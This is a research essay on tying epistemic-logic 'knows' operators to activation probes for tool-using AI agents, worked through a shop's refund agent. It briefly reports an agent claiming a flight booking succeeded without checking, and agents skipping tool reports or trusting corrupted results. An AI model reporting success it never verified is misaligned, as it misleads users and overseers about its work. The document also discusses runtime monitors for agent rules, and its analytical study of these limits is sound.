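# Grounding Knowledge Operators for AI Agents in Probes of Model Internals

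## Knowledge requirements, accessibility relations and probes

A knowledge requirement is a rule that lets an agent act only if the agent knows some fact. Some rules for AI agents take this form. An AI agent here is a system in which a large language model decides which software tools to call and when. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, defines "knows" exactly, in terms of the situations an agent cannot tell apart. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have developed probes, small classifiers that take the numbers inside a model and estimate, for instance, whether the model treats a sentence as true. It would be useful if a probe could settle whether a knowledge requirement holds, but whether it can is an open question, and even a very small example shows the difficulty.

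An online shop runs a customer-service agent with a tool named issue_refund. The agent may call this tool only if it knows the item was returned. In symbols:

G(refund → K returned)

G means "at every moment of every run", and the arrow means "only if". The proposition refund is true when the agent calls issue_refund, and returned is true once the item is back with the shop. The knowledge operator K means "the agent knows that".

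### What a log of tool calls leaves out

Most formal rules for agents today concern events and their order. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and defines a safety property as a formula about the sequence of an agent's actions and states, written in temporal logic, the logic of before and after. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach in Agent-C, a system that records every tool call's inputs and outputs and the state of the tools, and checks each proposed call against that record before allowing it. A developer can require the agent to look up a customer's ID successfully before it opens an order, and require the ID to match the order's owner. Another rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In the paper's retail and airline tests, Claude Sonnet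 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time unaided and 100% of the time with Agent-C.

The closest rule of this sort for the refund agent would require a query to the returns database before any call to issue_refund. It could also require that the reply was "returned". The rule is sensible, but an agent can satisfy it while violating the knowledge requirement, and vice versa.

An agent can run the query and fail to take in the answer. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, gave agents 158 questions that they could answer only by running a geochemistry simulator. When the simulator saved its report to a file instead of pasting it into the prompt, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42–60% of runs. The log of such a run shows a successful tool call followed by an answer, just as it would if the agent had read the report. (Usually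 the agents read another file instead, one they had asked the simulator to write, which held the same result with more digits.)

If the shop also recorded which files the agent opens, its log would show when a report went unopened, but not whether the agent used an opened report correctly. Zhang and colleagues reran all 11,007 simulator calls, which let them separate runs where the right number never reached the model from runs where it did. Of the GPT-5.2 runs in which the number had reached the model, 82.4% ended in the right answer, compared with 95.3% when the report came straight into the prompt. Often the agent had cut digits off the longer number when it should have rounded. A reader who had marked GPT-5.4's mistakes before this audit existed found the same problem in 12 of 55 cases, where the right value was there but the agent did not use it. Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal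 Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, makes the general point that a log entry recording a message from agent A to agent B does not show whether B understood it.

An agent can also accept a wrong answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports tests of 14 models whose tools returned corrupted results. On average, the agents adopted the corrupted result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. If a refund agent reads a false "returned" and believes it, the agent satisfies the query rule but does not know the item is back, because it isn't. Some agents don't check at all. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking flights announced success without looking at the page that would have confirmed the reservation, and put two flights marked "confirmed"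 into a real calendar.

An agent can also know without the query, for example if a warehouse worker has written to it directly. Adding that event to the rule helps only until another unforeseen source turns up. No list of events will be enough, because whether an event gives knowledge depends on what else could have happened, which a log does not record. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) describes a network of four agents, each holding a number, in which Agent 1 must print the largest. Agent 1 holds 75 and receives the message that Agent 2 holds 100. If every agent passes leftwards the larger of its own number and the one it has just received, Agent 1 now knows that the maximum is 100. If Agent 2 is only reporting its own number, Agent 1 does not know this, since Agent 3 might hold 150. If the network might contain a fifth agent, even all four numbers are not enough.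 The same message, arriving at the same place in the same sequence, can therefore give knowledge in one system and not in another.

### Worlds, accessibility and the operator K

Epistemic logic represents "what else could have happened" with possible worlds, an approach that goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). A possible world is one way things might be, complete enough to make each sentence of interest true or false. Three worlds are enough for the refund agent.

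| World | Where the item is | What the returns database shows |
|---|---|---|
| Back | with the shop | "returned" |
| Error | with the customer | "returned" |
| Out | with the customer | "not returned" |

The accessibility relation R links each world to the worlds that the agent, in that world, cannot rule out. If R links w to v, one writes w R v and says that v is accessible from w. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the standard truth clause:

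K p is true at w if and only if p is true at every v such that w R v.

Suppose the agent can see only the database. It can tell Out from the other two worlds, but it cannot tell Back from Error. So R links Back and Error to each other, and links each of the three worlds to itself. In Back, the item has arrived, the record is correct and the agent has read it, but K returned is false because Error is accessible and the item is not with the shop in Error. If we delete Error from the model, as we might for a shop whose records cannot be wrong, K returned becomes true in Back, even though nothing about the agent or its log has changed.

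This standard is severe. Any real database is occasionally wrong, and if the model includes a possible world for every conceivable mistake, the agent never knows that anything was returned and never pays anyone. Whoever writes the requirement must therefore decide which mistakes the model leaves out, and the truth clause provides no basis for that decision.

Moses derives R from a description of the agent. Each agent has a local state, which is all the information that counts as belonging to it at a given moment, and the agent cannot distinguish two situations if its local state is the same in both. (Such models are called interpreted systems.) He calls the resulting notion of knowledge "completely external" because it does not require the agent to compute anything or have any opinion. Under this definition, a lamp switch in the OFF position knows that the lamp is dark. Similarly, if the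 local state includes every file the agent could open, the agent knows the contents of the unopened reports described above. K tracks what the agent has taken in only if the local state is defined more narrowly.

Moses proves that many ordinary requirements imply knowledge requirements. Suppose the shop demands only that no refund go out unless the item is back, and the agent's local state completely determines whether it issues a refund. Then knowing that the item is back is also a necessary condition for the refund. If the agent issued a refund without knowing this, then by the truth clause there would be another possible situation in which its local state is the same and the item is not back. Because its local state determines the action, the agent would issue a refund there too, breaking the shop's rule. Moses's example is a cash machine that must pay only customers in good credit. When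 the line to the bank is down, the machine cannot know whether a customer's credit is good, so it has to turn away even a customer whose credit is excellent.

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same state can lead to a refund one time and not another. The argument still seems to hold if the model of the system includes every run the random choices could produce. If a refund is possible from a given state, it is also possible in the indistinguishable situation where the item is missing, so one of the runs includes a refund in that situation.

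Since whatever is known is true, the rules G(refund → returned) and G(refund → K returned) are equivalent across a whole system of this kind. They still differ within a single run. An agent that issues a refund after correctly guessing that the item was returned breaks only the rule requiring knowledge. Agent-C can check the shop's records when the agent makes the call, which would block refunds based on wrong guesses but would not distinguish correct guesses from knowledge.

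### Four principles and the relations they need

The laws K obeys depend on the properties of R. The table below gives part of this correspondence, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each formula in the middle column holds for every choice of propositions exactly when R has the property on the right.

| Principle | Formula | Property of R |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | K p → p | Reflexive: w R w for every w |
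| Closure under implication | K(p → q) → (K p → K q) | None |
| Positive introspection | K p → K K p | Transitive: if w R v and v R u, then w R u |
| Negative introspection | ¬K p → K ¬K p | Euclidean: if w R v and w R u, then v R u |

Few people dispute factivity, the principle that whatever is known is true. It fails in the following model of an agent that trusts the database completely. In Back the agent considers only Back possible, and in Out only Out. In Error, where the record is wrong, it also considers only Back possible. The item is with the shop in every world accessible from Error, so the clause makes K returned true in Error, although the item is with the customer. Factivity fails because Error is not accessible from itself. The relation is still suitable for belief, which can be mistaken. Making Error accessible from itself makes K returned false in Error and restores factivity.

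Closure under implication holds whatever properties the accessibility relation has. Suppose the agent knows that the item is back but not which of three shelves it is on, so three worlds are accessible, one for each shelf. Suppose it also knows the shop's policy that a customer who has returned an item is owed money. In all three worlds the item is back and the policy holds, so the customer is owed money in all three, and the agent knows it. Applied repeatedly, the principle produces logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the derivation. Hintikka noted that people are not like this, since someone may know p and fail to see that q follows. The textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic*, from *Logic 2: Modal Logic*, suggests reading K as implicit knowledge, the information an agent has whether or not it has worked out what follows.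 On that reading, an agent with a purchase date and a forty-clause refund policy knows whether a refund is due before it has done any reasoning.

Positive introspection can fail for an agent that judges returns by weighing parcels. The item is inside only if the parcel weighs more than 1.05 kg, and the three possible worlds are parcels of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 kg. The scale can distinguish weights 0.2 kg apart but not 0.1 kg apart. At 1.2 kg the agent cannot rule out 1.1 kg, but both are above 1.05 kg, so it knows the parcel is heavy enough. At 1.1 kg it cannot rule out 1.0 kg, so it does not know this. The agent at 1.2 kg therefore knows the parcel is heavy enough but does not know that it knows, because the weight might be 1.1 kg. The accessibility relation is not transitive, since it links 1.2 to 1.1 and 1.1 to 1.0 but not 1.2 to 1.0. Timothy Williamson's objection to positive introspection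 relies on similarly inexact observation.

Negative introspection is the principle that an agent which does not know something knows that it doesn't. It fails in the earlier example with worlds Back, Error and Out if each world has access to itself and the only other link runs from Error to Back. In Error, the agent does not know the item is back, because it isn't. But Error has access to Back, where the agent does know the item is back. So in Error the agent cannot rule out that it knows. The Euclidean property would require a link from Back to Error, which this relation lacks.

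That last relation fits what many philosophers would say, that someone with good evidence in an ordinary situation has knowledge even though a deceived person would have the same experiences. The textbook chapter argues that we know we have hands, while a brain in a vat does not know that it has hands and cannot tell that it lacks this knowledge. Hintikka also rejected negative introspection, but he accepted positive introspection. Computer scientists mostly accept both because they define the relation by sameness of local state. Such a relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it has all the properties in the table, and the resulting logic is called S5. For the refund agent, the disagreement is about whether a correct record gives knowledge when a false record would have looked the same. Under S5 it does not, unless the model leaves Error out.

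### Activations and probes

The language model inside the agent is almost always a transformer, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain how one works in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The model receives a text, which for the refund agent would include the shop's instructions, the customer's messages and the replies from tools. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a large model. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. A tool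 call is text produced in this way, which the surrounding software recognises and carries out.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. For the word "returned" in a database reply to influence the decision to call issue_refund, attention has to carry information from that word's position to the position where the model writes the call. Attention may fail to do this, and then the word has no effect even though it is in the prompt. The activations therefore seem a better place than the log to find out what the agent took in.

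A probe takes activations as its input and never sees the text itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to judging from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about. The usual kind is linear. Let h be the vector at one token after one layer. The probe consists of a direction d, which is another vector of the same length, and a number b, and it computes

score = σ(d·h + b)

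where d·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks d and b so that true sentences in a labelled set score high and false ones low. With two dimensions in place of thousands, suppose d = (1, 0.5) and b = −1. An activation of (2, 1) gives 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and a score of about 0.82. An activation of (0, −1) gives −1.5 and a score of about 0.18. If true and false sentences separate along d in this way, d is a candidate truth direction.

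To apply such a probe to the refund agent, one could copy its transcript up to just before the refund, append the sentence "The item was returned", run the model on the result and compute the score at the last token. A high score is evidence that the model represents the sentence as true at that moment, but it is not conclusive, because the direction may separate true from false sentences in the training set by some other difference, such as how often people write sentences of that kind. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating a representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model in producing its output. They hold that a representation can meet each condition to varying degrees.

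### One score, many worlds

Suppose an ideal probe gives "The item was returned" a score of 0.97 just before the refund. This score for one sentence at one state does not establish K returned, because the truth clause requires the item to be with the shop in every world accessible from that state. Whether it is there is a fact about parcels and databases that the agent's activations at one moment do not contain.

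Two shops run the same agent. One shop's returns records are never wrong, and the other's are wrong one time in fifty. A customer sends the same message to both, both databases output "returned", and both items really are back. The two models compute the same activations, so any probe gives the same score. But if the one-in-fifty mistake counts as a possible world, K returned is true in the first shop and false in the second. The probe's inability to tell the shops apart is not a flaw in the probe, since nothing inside the model differs.

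A probe could still be useful for this purpose. If R relates situations in which the agent's internal state is the same, then K returned has the same truth value in all situations that share a state. Once the set of possible situations is fixed, some function from states to truth values gives exactly the right answer. A probe might compute or approximate that function, but we can't tell from the probe itself whether it does. Under the one-way relation from the negative introspection example, no such function exists, because K returned is true in Back and false in Error while the agent's state is the same in both.

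There are at least three ways one might try to get from scores to an operator. The most literal is to build R from the model's states, linking two situations whenever their activations are the same or close enough. Sulc's method for learning a relation from data could be adapted to this. It gives each pair of worlds a degree of access between 0 and 1, and one version computes that degree from a list of features for each world. Activations might serve as those features. The value of K p at w is then roughly the smallest value of 1 − A + p over all worlds v, where A is the degree of access from w to v and p is 1 or 0 according to whether the proposition holds at v. If Back has access to itself at degree 1, to Error at 0.3 and to Out at 0, then K returned has the value 0.7 in Back. Sulc presents the case studies as illustrations and says that simpler methods do as well on most of them. None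 of the case studies starts from a language model's activations. Linking situations whose activations are close enough also means that positive introspection may fail, because closeness is not transitive, as the parcels showed.

Another approach is to use the scores without comparing states. The sentences that score above a chosen threshold form a yes-set, which is treated as a record of what the agent accepts. This set determines an accessibility relation, on which a world is accessible when every sentence in the set is true there. But when the record is false and the agent believes it, the yes-set contains the false sentence "The item was returned", so Error is not accessible from itself. As with the trusting agent, the resulting operator is belief. The operator can also apply to sentences outside the yes-set. If the policy and the return score above the threshold but "The customer is owed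 money" scores below it, the agent still counts as believing that sentence, because closure holds on every accessibility relation.

The remaining option is to treat the readout as an algorithm that can answer yes, no or nothing definite to a query such as whether the item was returned. Logicians write X p when the agent's knowledge algorithm answers yes to p, and X does not have to obey closure or any of the other laws of K. Connecting X to K requires a separate claim, soundness, which says that K p is true whenever the algorithm answers yes to p. If soundness holds for the refund question, G(refund → X returned) implies G(refund → K returned), and the shop can enforce the rule about X, which it can check at the moment of the call. The agent would sometimes withhold a refund that it knows is due. However, soundness has to hold in every situation the agent might be in, including those where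 the database is wrong, and a high score in any one of them does not establish it.

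## Choosing what "knows" must mean in the requirement

Soundness ties a probe's answer to K, so before testing for soundness, the shop has to decide whether K is what it means by "knows". It can choose from at least four senses of the word.

In the information sense, the agent knows the item was returned when its state rules out every possible situation in which the item is elsewhere. Moses defines K this way, and the definition doesn't require the agent to infer anything. If an agent's prompt contains an encrypted customer name and its key, the agent knows the name in this sense even if it never decrypts it.

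In the decodability sense, the agent knows a sentence if the sentence is true and a stated procedure recovers it from the agent's state. The procedure might be a linear probe at a particular layer, trained on a particular set of sentences. Such a probe would presumably fail on the encrypted name. This sense is the easiest to check, but the answer depends on the procedure, and a procedure may recover information that the model never uses.

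A third option is true belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* calls "lightweight" knowledge. If a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the answer seems to be the number who say "Vienna", however they arrived at that answer. Most philosophers who accept this sense also recognise a stronger one, because a true belief can be a lucky guess. Someone who is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails doesn't know that it will, even if it does.

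The stronger sense requires the belief to be justified or reliable as well as true. Internalists hold that justification depends only on the believer's internal states, while process reliabilists hold that it depends on whether the belief comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. In the earlier example of the two shops, the agents have identical activations, but one shop's records are wrong one time in fifty. If an agent's internal states consist only of its activations, an internalist must judge both agents' beliefs justified or neither. A reliabilist could judge them differently, but only by looking at the shops' error rates.

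Even justified true belief may not be knowledge, as Edmund Gettier argued in 1963. Suppose the returns database crashed last week and has shown "returned" for every order since. The agent has no evidence of the fault, and the customer happens to have returned the item. The agent's belief that the item was returned is justified, for an internalist, but true only by luck.

These senses do not form a ladder from weak to strong:

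| Situation | Information | True belief | Reliable true belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's state settles that the item is back, but the agent has not worked this out | Yes | No | No |
| The agent believes an unreliable customer, and the item is back | No | Yes | No |
| The agent believes a record of a kind that is right 98% of the time, and the item is back | No, if wrong records are among the possible worlds | Yes | Yes, if 98% is reliable enough |

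So an agent can meet a reliabilist standard for knowledge and still lack K, because K allows no exceptions among the accessible worlds. In all three situations, whether the sentence can be decoded depends on the method.

### Five definitions and their axioms

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and sketch a modal logic for each. They start from S4, which has closure under implication, factivity and positive introspection. None of their definitions adds negative introspection.

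| Definition | A model knows p when | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| tb (true belief) | p is true, and the model believes p, believes whatever follows from p, and believes nothing that implies p is false | S4; knowledge implies belief; belief is consistent and closed under implication |
| j (justified) | p is true, and the model believes p with a partly interpretable justification | S4; whatever the model knows has a justification |
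| g (*sui generis*, "of its own kind") | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Closure and consistency, but not factivity; positive introspection left open |
| v (virtue) | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at truth | As for j, with a different semantics for justification |
| p (predictive) | the model probably has tb-knowledge of p and of p's relevant consequences | S4 in a probabilistic form; belief in consequences with probability above, say, 0.95 |

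The tb and p definitions are versions of true belief, and the j and v definitions are versions of the stronger sense. The g definition resembles the information sense but allows falsehoods in the bank, which makes it a poor choice for refunds.

The logical sketches need repair before anyone could check a requirement against them. The appendix remarks at one point that the virtue operator lacks factivity, although the definition requires p to be true. The closure principle for belief is also too strong as written. Writing B for this kind of belief, it is

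B p → ((p → q) → B q)

If the inner arrow is the "if … then" of propositional logic, p → q is true whenever q is true, so a model that believed anything would believe every truth. The definition in words avoids this because it covers only what follows logically from p.

The choice of definition can decide whether a model counts as knowing something. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Fierro and colleagues conclude that it does not tb-know that platypuses are mammals, since its other two answers together imply that they aren't. But it does j-know this, because it could explain the classification step by step, and it p-knows it, because the rule about eggs is right nearly all the time. (I would add only that the contradiction disappears if "mammals do not lay eggs" allows exceptions, as it usually does in conversation.)

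They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition did best across the two groups, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreeing with it. The groups split on true belief, with 49% of philosophers disagreeing with it and 52% of computer scientists agreeing. If a requirement just says "knows", the engineers who build the agent may therefore interpret it differently from whoever drafted it.

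### Attitudes and a log of them

Most of these definitions assume that a model has beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should interpret AI systems through propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be so. This requires identifying the proposition as well as the active concepts, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them. It also requires identifying the attitude. The refund agent might believe that the item was returned, or it might merely suppose so while working out what it would then owe the customer. Only the belief should count towards the requirement, so a probe that responds to both will attribute too much knowledge.

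Chalmers argues that one can define "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind, in reply to people who deny that AI systems have minds and therefore beliefs. For example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70, and these states explain what it does. Such attitudes seem sufficient here, since the shop cares about what controls the refund, not whether the agent is conscious.

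Chalmers's central proposal is thought logging, a system that would record an AI system's attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgment with credence (degree of belief) 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. With such a log, the shop could check for true belief by looking for the judgment "the item was returned" just before the refund and comparing it with the facts. To check for reliable belief, the shop would also need to know where the judgment came from. Reason logging, an extension Chalmers suggests, would record this.

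Nobody can build such a log yet. A complete one would probably be infinite, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Standard probes need separate training for each proposition, on cases where the researchers already know the answer. A model's written reasoning comes in sentences, but it is often wrong about what led to the output. However, a shop that cares about one proposition needs much less than a full log, and Chalmers allows for a version that answers queries instead of listing everything.

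He also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, which are inactive but can become active. Someone asleep still believes, dispositionally, that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, activations encode occurrent attitudes and weights encode dispositional ones. A permission to refund presumably requires an occurrent belief, since an inactive belief cannot guide the refund. A rule that an agent must not know a patient's name should also cover dispositional knowledge, because the model may have memorised the name in training and a later prompt could bring it out. A database reply that the agent read twenty steps ago fits neither category neatly, because it is not in the weights and may not be active.

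### Permissions and the knowledge of preconditions

The rule "Refund only if you know the item was returned" is a permission. If a monitor credits the agent with knowledge it lacks, the monitor allows a refund that the rule forbids. If the monitor misses knowledge the agent has, it delays the customer's refund, which is annoying but doesn't break the rule.

Permissions tend to become knowledge requirements even when they are written without any mention of knowledge. The earlier argument about the cash machine is an instance of what Moses calls the Knowledge of Preconditions principle: if φ is a necessary condition for an action, then so is knowing φ. His theorem covers "conscious" actions, meaning those that the agent's local state fully determines. An agent that took such an action without knowing φ would also take it in an indistinguishable situation where φ is false. The proof doesn't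 depend on the agent being a computer, and Moses applies the principle to a jellyfish that never stings its own flesh, whose stinging cells must "know" what they are touching.

The principle yields knowledge only in the information sense. It does not show that the agent believes φ or that anyone can decode φ from its state. A shop that wants either of these has to require it separately.

Most shops would also tolerate an occasional wrong refund, and then the theorem no longer applies. Zamir and Moses (2020) prove a version for this case in *Probably Approximately Knowing*. They define the agent's degree of belief in φ as the probability of φ given the agent's local state. This probability is a property of the whole system, not something the agent computes. They show that the agent's average degree of belief in φ when it acts equals the probability that φ is true when it acts. This assumes,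 roughly, that in any given local state the agent is equally likely to act whether φ is true or false.

Suppose 99% of refunds are for items that really are back. Then the average degree of belief at a refund is 0.99, which falls short of certainty by 0.01. The shortfall can exceed 0.1 in at most a tenth of refunds, since otherwise the average shortfall would be higher than 0.01. So the degree of belief is at least 0.9 in at least 90% of refunds. In general, if the success rate is 1 − ε², the degree of belief is at least 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases.

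The remaining cases can be bad. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob should fire together, and Alice sends Bob two messages, each with a 10% chance of getting lost. Bob fires if he receives at least one, and tells Alice whether he received any. Alice fires regardless. They fire together 99% of the time, above the required 95%, but in 0.9% of cases Alice fires after Bob has told her that he received nothing. A refund agent could likewise meet a 95% target while sometimes paying out when the screen shows "not returned". A shop that objects to this has to write a requirement for knowledge, or a minimum degree of belief, into the rule itself.

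### Duties and secrets

For a duty such as "If you know of a breach, report it", the dangerous error is failing to detect that the agent knew. If a monitor wrongly concludes that an agent did not know about a data breach, it excuses the agent's silence. Attributing too much knowledge leads to unnecessary reports, which someone can usually check.

In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan model duties of this kind using an S5 operator, K. Uma, a physician, has no obligation to treat her sick neighbour Sam until his daughter Ann tells her that he is ill. This works because in their model Ann says he is ill only when it is true. If Ann might be lying, Uma cannot infer that Sam is ill, so she does not know it, and a duty that depends on K never arises. The same would happen to a security agent whose alarms are occasionally false. For obligations that further information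 can override, Pacuit and colleagues use justified belief, which seems the better choice for breaches as well.

A duty that depends on knowledge also gives an agent a reason to stay ignorant, since an agent that never opens the security log never has to report anything. Pacuit and colleagues contrast Uma with a hospital whose patient is having a heart attack. The hospital must be aware of the patient's condition at all times and cannot plead ignorance. An agent responsible for security is more like the hospital, so its duty should include reading the log.

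Secrecy rules are also vulnerable to missed knowledge. Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent must not know a patient's name. Logicians usually express secrecy as one party knowing something that the others don't, according to *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (2026). If the agent reads the correct name in a file, but the possible worlds include misspelt files, K is false and the rule wrongly counts as satisfied. Even a better definition of "knows" may not be enough. In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill (2018) roughly define secrecy to mean that the other agent cannot rule out any possibility. By that standard, an agent that has narrowed the name down to two candidates has breached secrecy, even though it doesn't know the name.

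### Why one setting cannot serve all three

| Rule | Formula | Dangerous error | What the readout needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | G(refund → K returned) | Attributing knowledge the agent lacks | Soundness: X p → K p |
| Duty | G(K breach → report) | Missing knowledge the agent has | The converse: K p → X p |
| Secrecy | G ¬K name | Missing knowledge the agent has | The converse: K p → X p |

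As before, X means that the readout returns yes, and K stands for whichever sense of "knows" the specifier has chosen. If the readout returns yes whenever the agent knows of a breach, an agent that reports on every yes fulfils its duty. If the readout also never returns yes for the patient's name, the agent does not know the name. Soundness alone guarantees neither result, because a readout that always returns no is sound.

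Suppose a company uses the same probe, with one threshold, for all three rules. A customer falsely claims to have sent an item back, and "The item was returned" scores 0.8. The security agent reads about a real breach among many routine errors, and "There was a breach" scores 0.6. The patient's name appeared once, many pages ago, and the sentence giving it scores 0.3. No single threshold works for all three rules, because it must be above 0.8 to block the refund, at most 0.6 to trigger the report, and at most 0.3 to catch the leaked name.

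Separate thresholds would fix this example, but the choice of possible worlds creates the same tension. Adding worlds in which records are wrong makes K true less often, so the permission becomes stricter and the other two rules become laxer.

The conflict can even arise over one sentence. Suppose the shop adds a duty to its permission, so that the agent must refund the customer within a day if it knows the item was returned. To be safe, the shop reads "knows" strictly in the permission, with a threshold of 0.9, and generously in the duty, with a threshold of 0.6. If the score stays at 0.7 all day, the agent must issue the refund and must not issue it. The shop could avoid this by having the lower threshold trigger a check, such as asking the warehouse to look for the parcel, and requiring the refund only when the score reaches the higher threshold.

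## Deciding which parts of the system count as the agent

All three rules concern what "the agent" knows, but an AI agent has no obvious boundary. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines it as a language model coupled with a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that assembles the model's prompts, runs its tools and stores its memory. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses a larger unit that also includes the environment and whoever delegates authority to the system. A probe reads only the model's activations. K returned has no definite meaning until the shop picks one of these as "the agent", because K depends on which information counts as the agent's.

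### An unopened file under four boundaries

There are at least four places to draw the line:

- The single-pass boundary contains one forward pass, the computation that produces one token. The agent's information is whatever has reached the position where the model writes that token.
- The context boundary contains the model and all the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once.
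- The memory boundary adds saved notes and files that the scaffold can search and copy into the context.
- The scaffold boundary adds the tools and any sub-agents, which are further copies of a model working on parts of the task.

Suppose the warehouse confirms on Monday that an item has come back, and the scaffold saves this to a memory file. On Tuesday the customer starts a new conversation and asks for a refund. The agent could open the file, but it calls issue_refund without doing so. The shop does have the item. To set aside the problem of wrong records, suppose also that the shop's files contain no false entries in any of the possible worlds.

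| Boundary | Is K returned true? | What a probe can see |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | No. The pass could be identical with the item still at the customer's house | The activations of this pass, which carry nothing from the file |
| Context | No. Nothing in the conversation settles where the item is | The activations at every token in the context, which carry nothing from the file |
| Memory | Yes. The file would be different if the item were missing | The same activations as under the context boundary, but not the file |
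| Scaffold | Yes, because of the file, and also because of the returns database if that counts as a tool | The activations of each model, but not the files, databases or code |

The single-pass and context verdicts agree here but can differ. If the word "returned" appears many pages back in the context and attention fails to carry it forward, the context still determines the answer, but the single pass does not.

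The probe's score for the refunding model is the same in every row. Pasting the file into the prompt and running the probe again might well raise the score, but the new score would apply to an agent that had read the file.

Widening the boundary can only add to what the agent knows about a plain fact like this one, because the larger state rules out every possibility the smaller one does, and perhaps more. This makes a permission easier to satisfy and a duty or secrecy rule harder to satisfy.

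The memory boundary also allows refunds that are correct only by luck. Under it, Tuesday's refund meets the requirement. But if the file had contained "not returned", the agent would still have left it unopened and issued the refund, and K returned would have been false. The system as a whole therefore violates the rule, because G covers every run, but a monitor that checks one run at a time would flag only the refund issued when the file contained "not returned". Under the context boundary, it would flag both.

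### The bare model and the system around it

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, separates the bare model, which only predicts words, from the system built around it. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and Shanahan calls confusing the two a category mistake. The whole system is at least the right kind of thing to have beliefs, but he thinks a simple question-answering system still has none, because a believer must be able to revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world. An agent that can query a returns database and change course comes closer to meeting this requirement than that simple system does.

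This is a reason to look beyond the single pass, but it doesn't show how far beyond it to look. The parts that make a system capable of belief need not be the parts that hold a given belief. People need eyes to find out about parcels, for example, but they don't store their beliefs about parcels in their eyes. Shanahan also notes that "Wikipedia knew" is a figure of speech, although an encyclopedia contains plenty of knowledge. Saying that the memory file alone knows something would likewise be a figure of speech. He also holds that nothing inside a bare model can be sensitive to truth, in which case a truth probe could at best find something that correlates with truth. Whether he is right about this seems to me a question for experiments, which the definition of a language model can't settle.

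Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, puts the boundary around a conversation. On his view, a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory, not to the abstract model or the hardware running it. This fits the context boundary, or the memory boundary if the thread includes saved notes. It fits less easily with a file that fifty conversations share.

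### Otto's notebook and the retrieval store

The best-known argument for counting such a file is in Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook plays the role for him that memory plays for her. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also compares agents' external storage to a notebook. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing, and a retrieval store may have only some of them.

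Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, but agents often fail to consult their notes. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, gave four models of the GPT-5 family a trip-planning conversation in which they could see only the last four messages but could save and search notes. The user stated five constraints early on and asked for them at the end. The agents saved up to 17 notes and searched them once per run, and the search returned at most eight. Depending on the model, they recalled 3.6 to 4.8 constraints on average, and the store held every constraint they missed. Their instructions were to search only when the user asked for earlier information, so the single search was due more to the set-up than to any habit of the models. But Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, found that when the subject was familiar, GPT-4o-mini would skip a lookup it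 was supposed to make and answer from its training instead.

The notebook is also available without difficulty. Khan and Lipizzi take this to mean that lookup must be fast, and they tested the effect of speed on agents sorting 24 security alerts, half of them duplicates. Before each investigation, the scaffold checked the store for an earlier one, with at most 100 milliseconds of lookup time per turn. With a fast store, the agents repeated none of the 12 duplicate investigations. When each lookup took an extra 110 milliseconds, no check fitted within the limit, and the agents repeated 7.2 of them on average. The search must also return the right notes, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that retrieval quality matters more than the size of the store.

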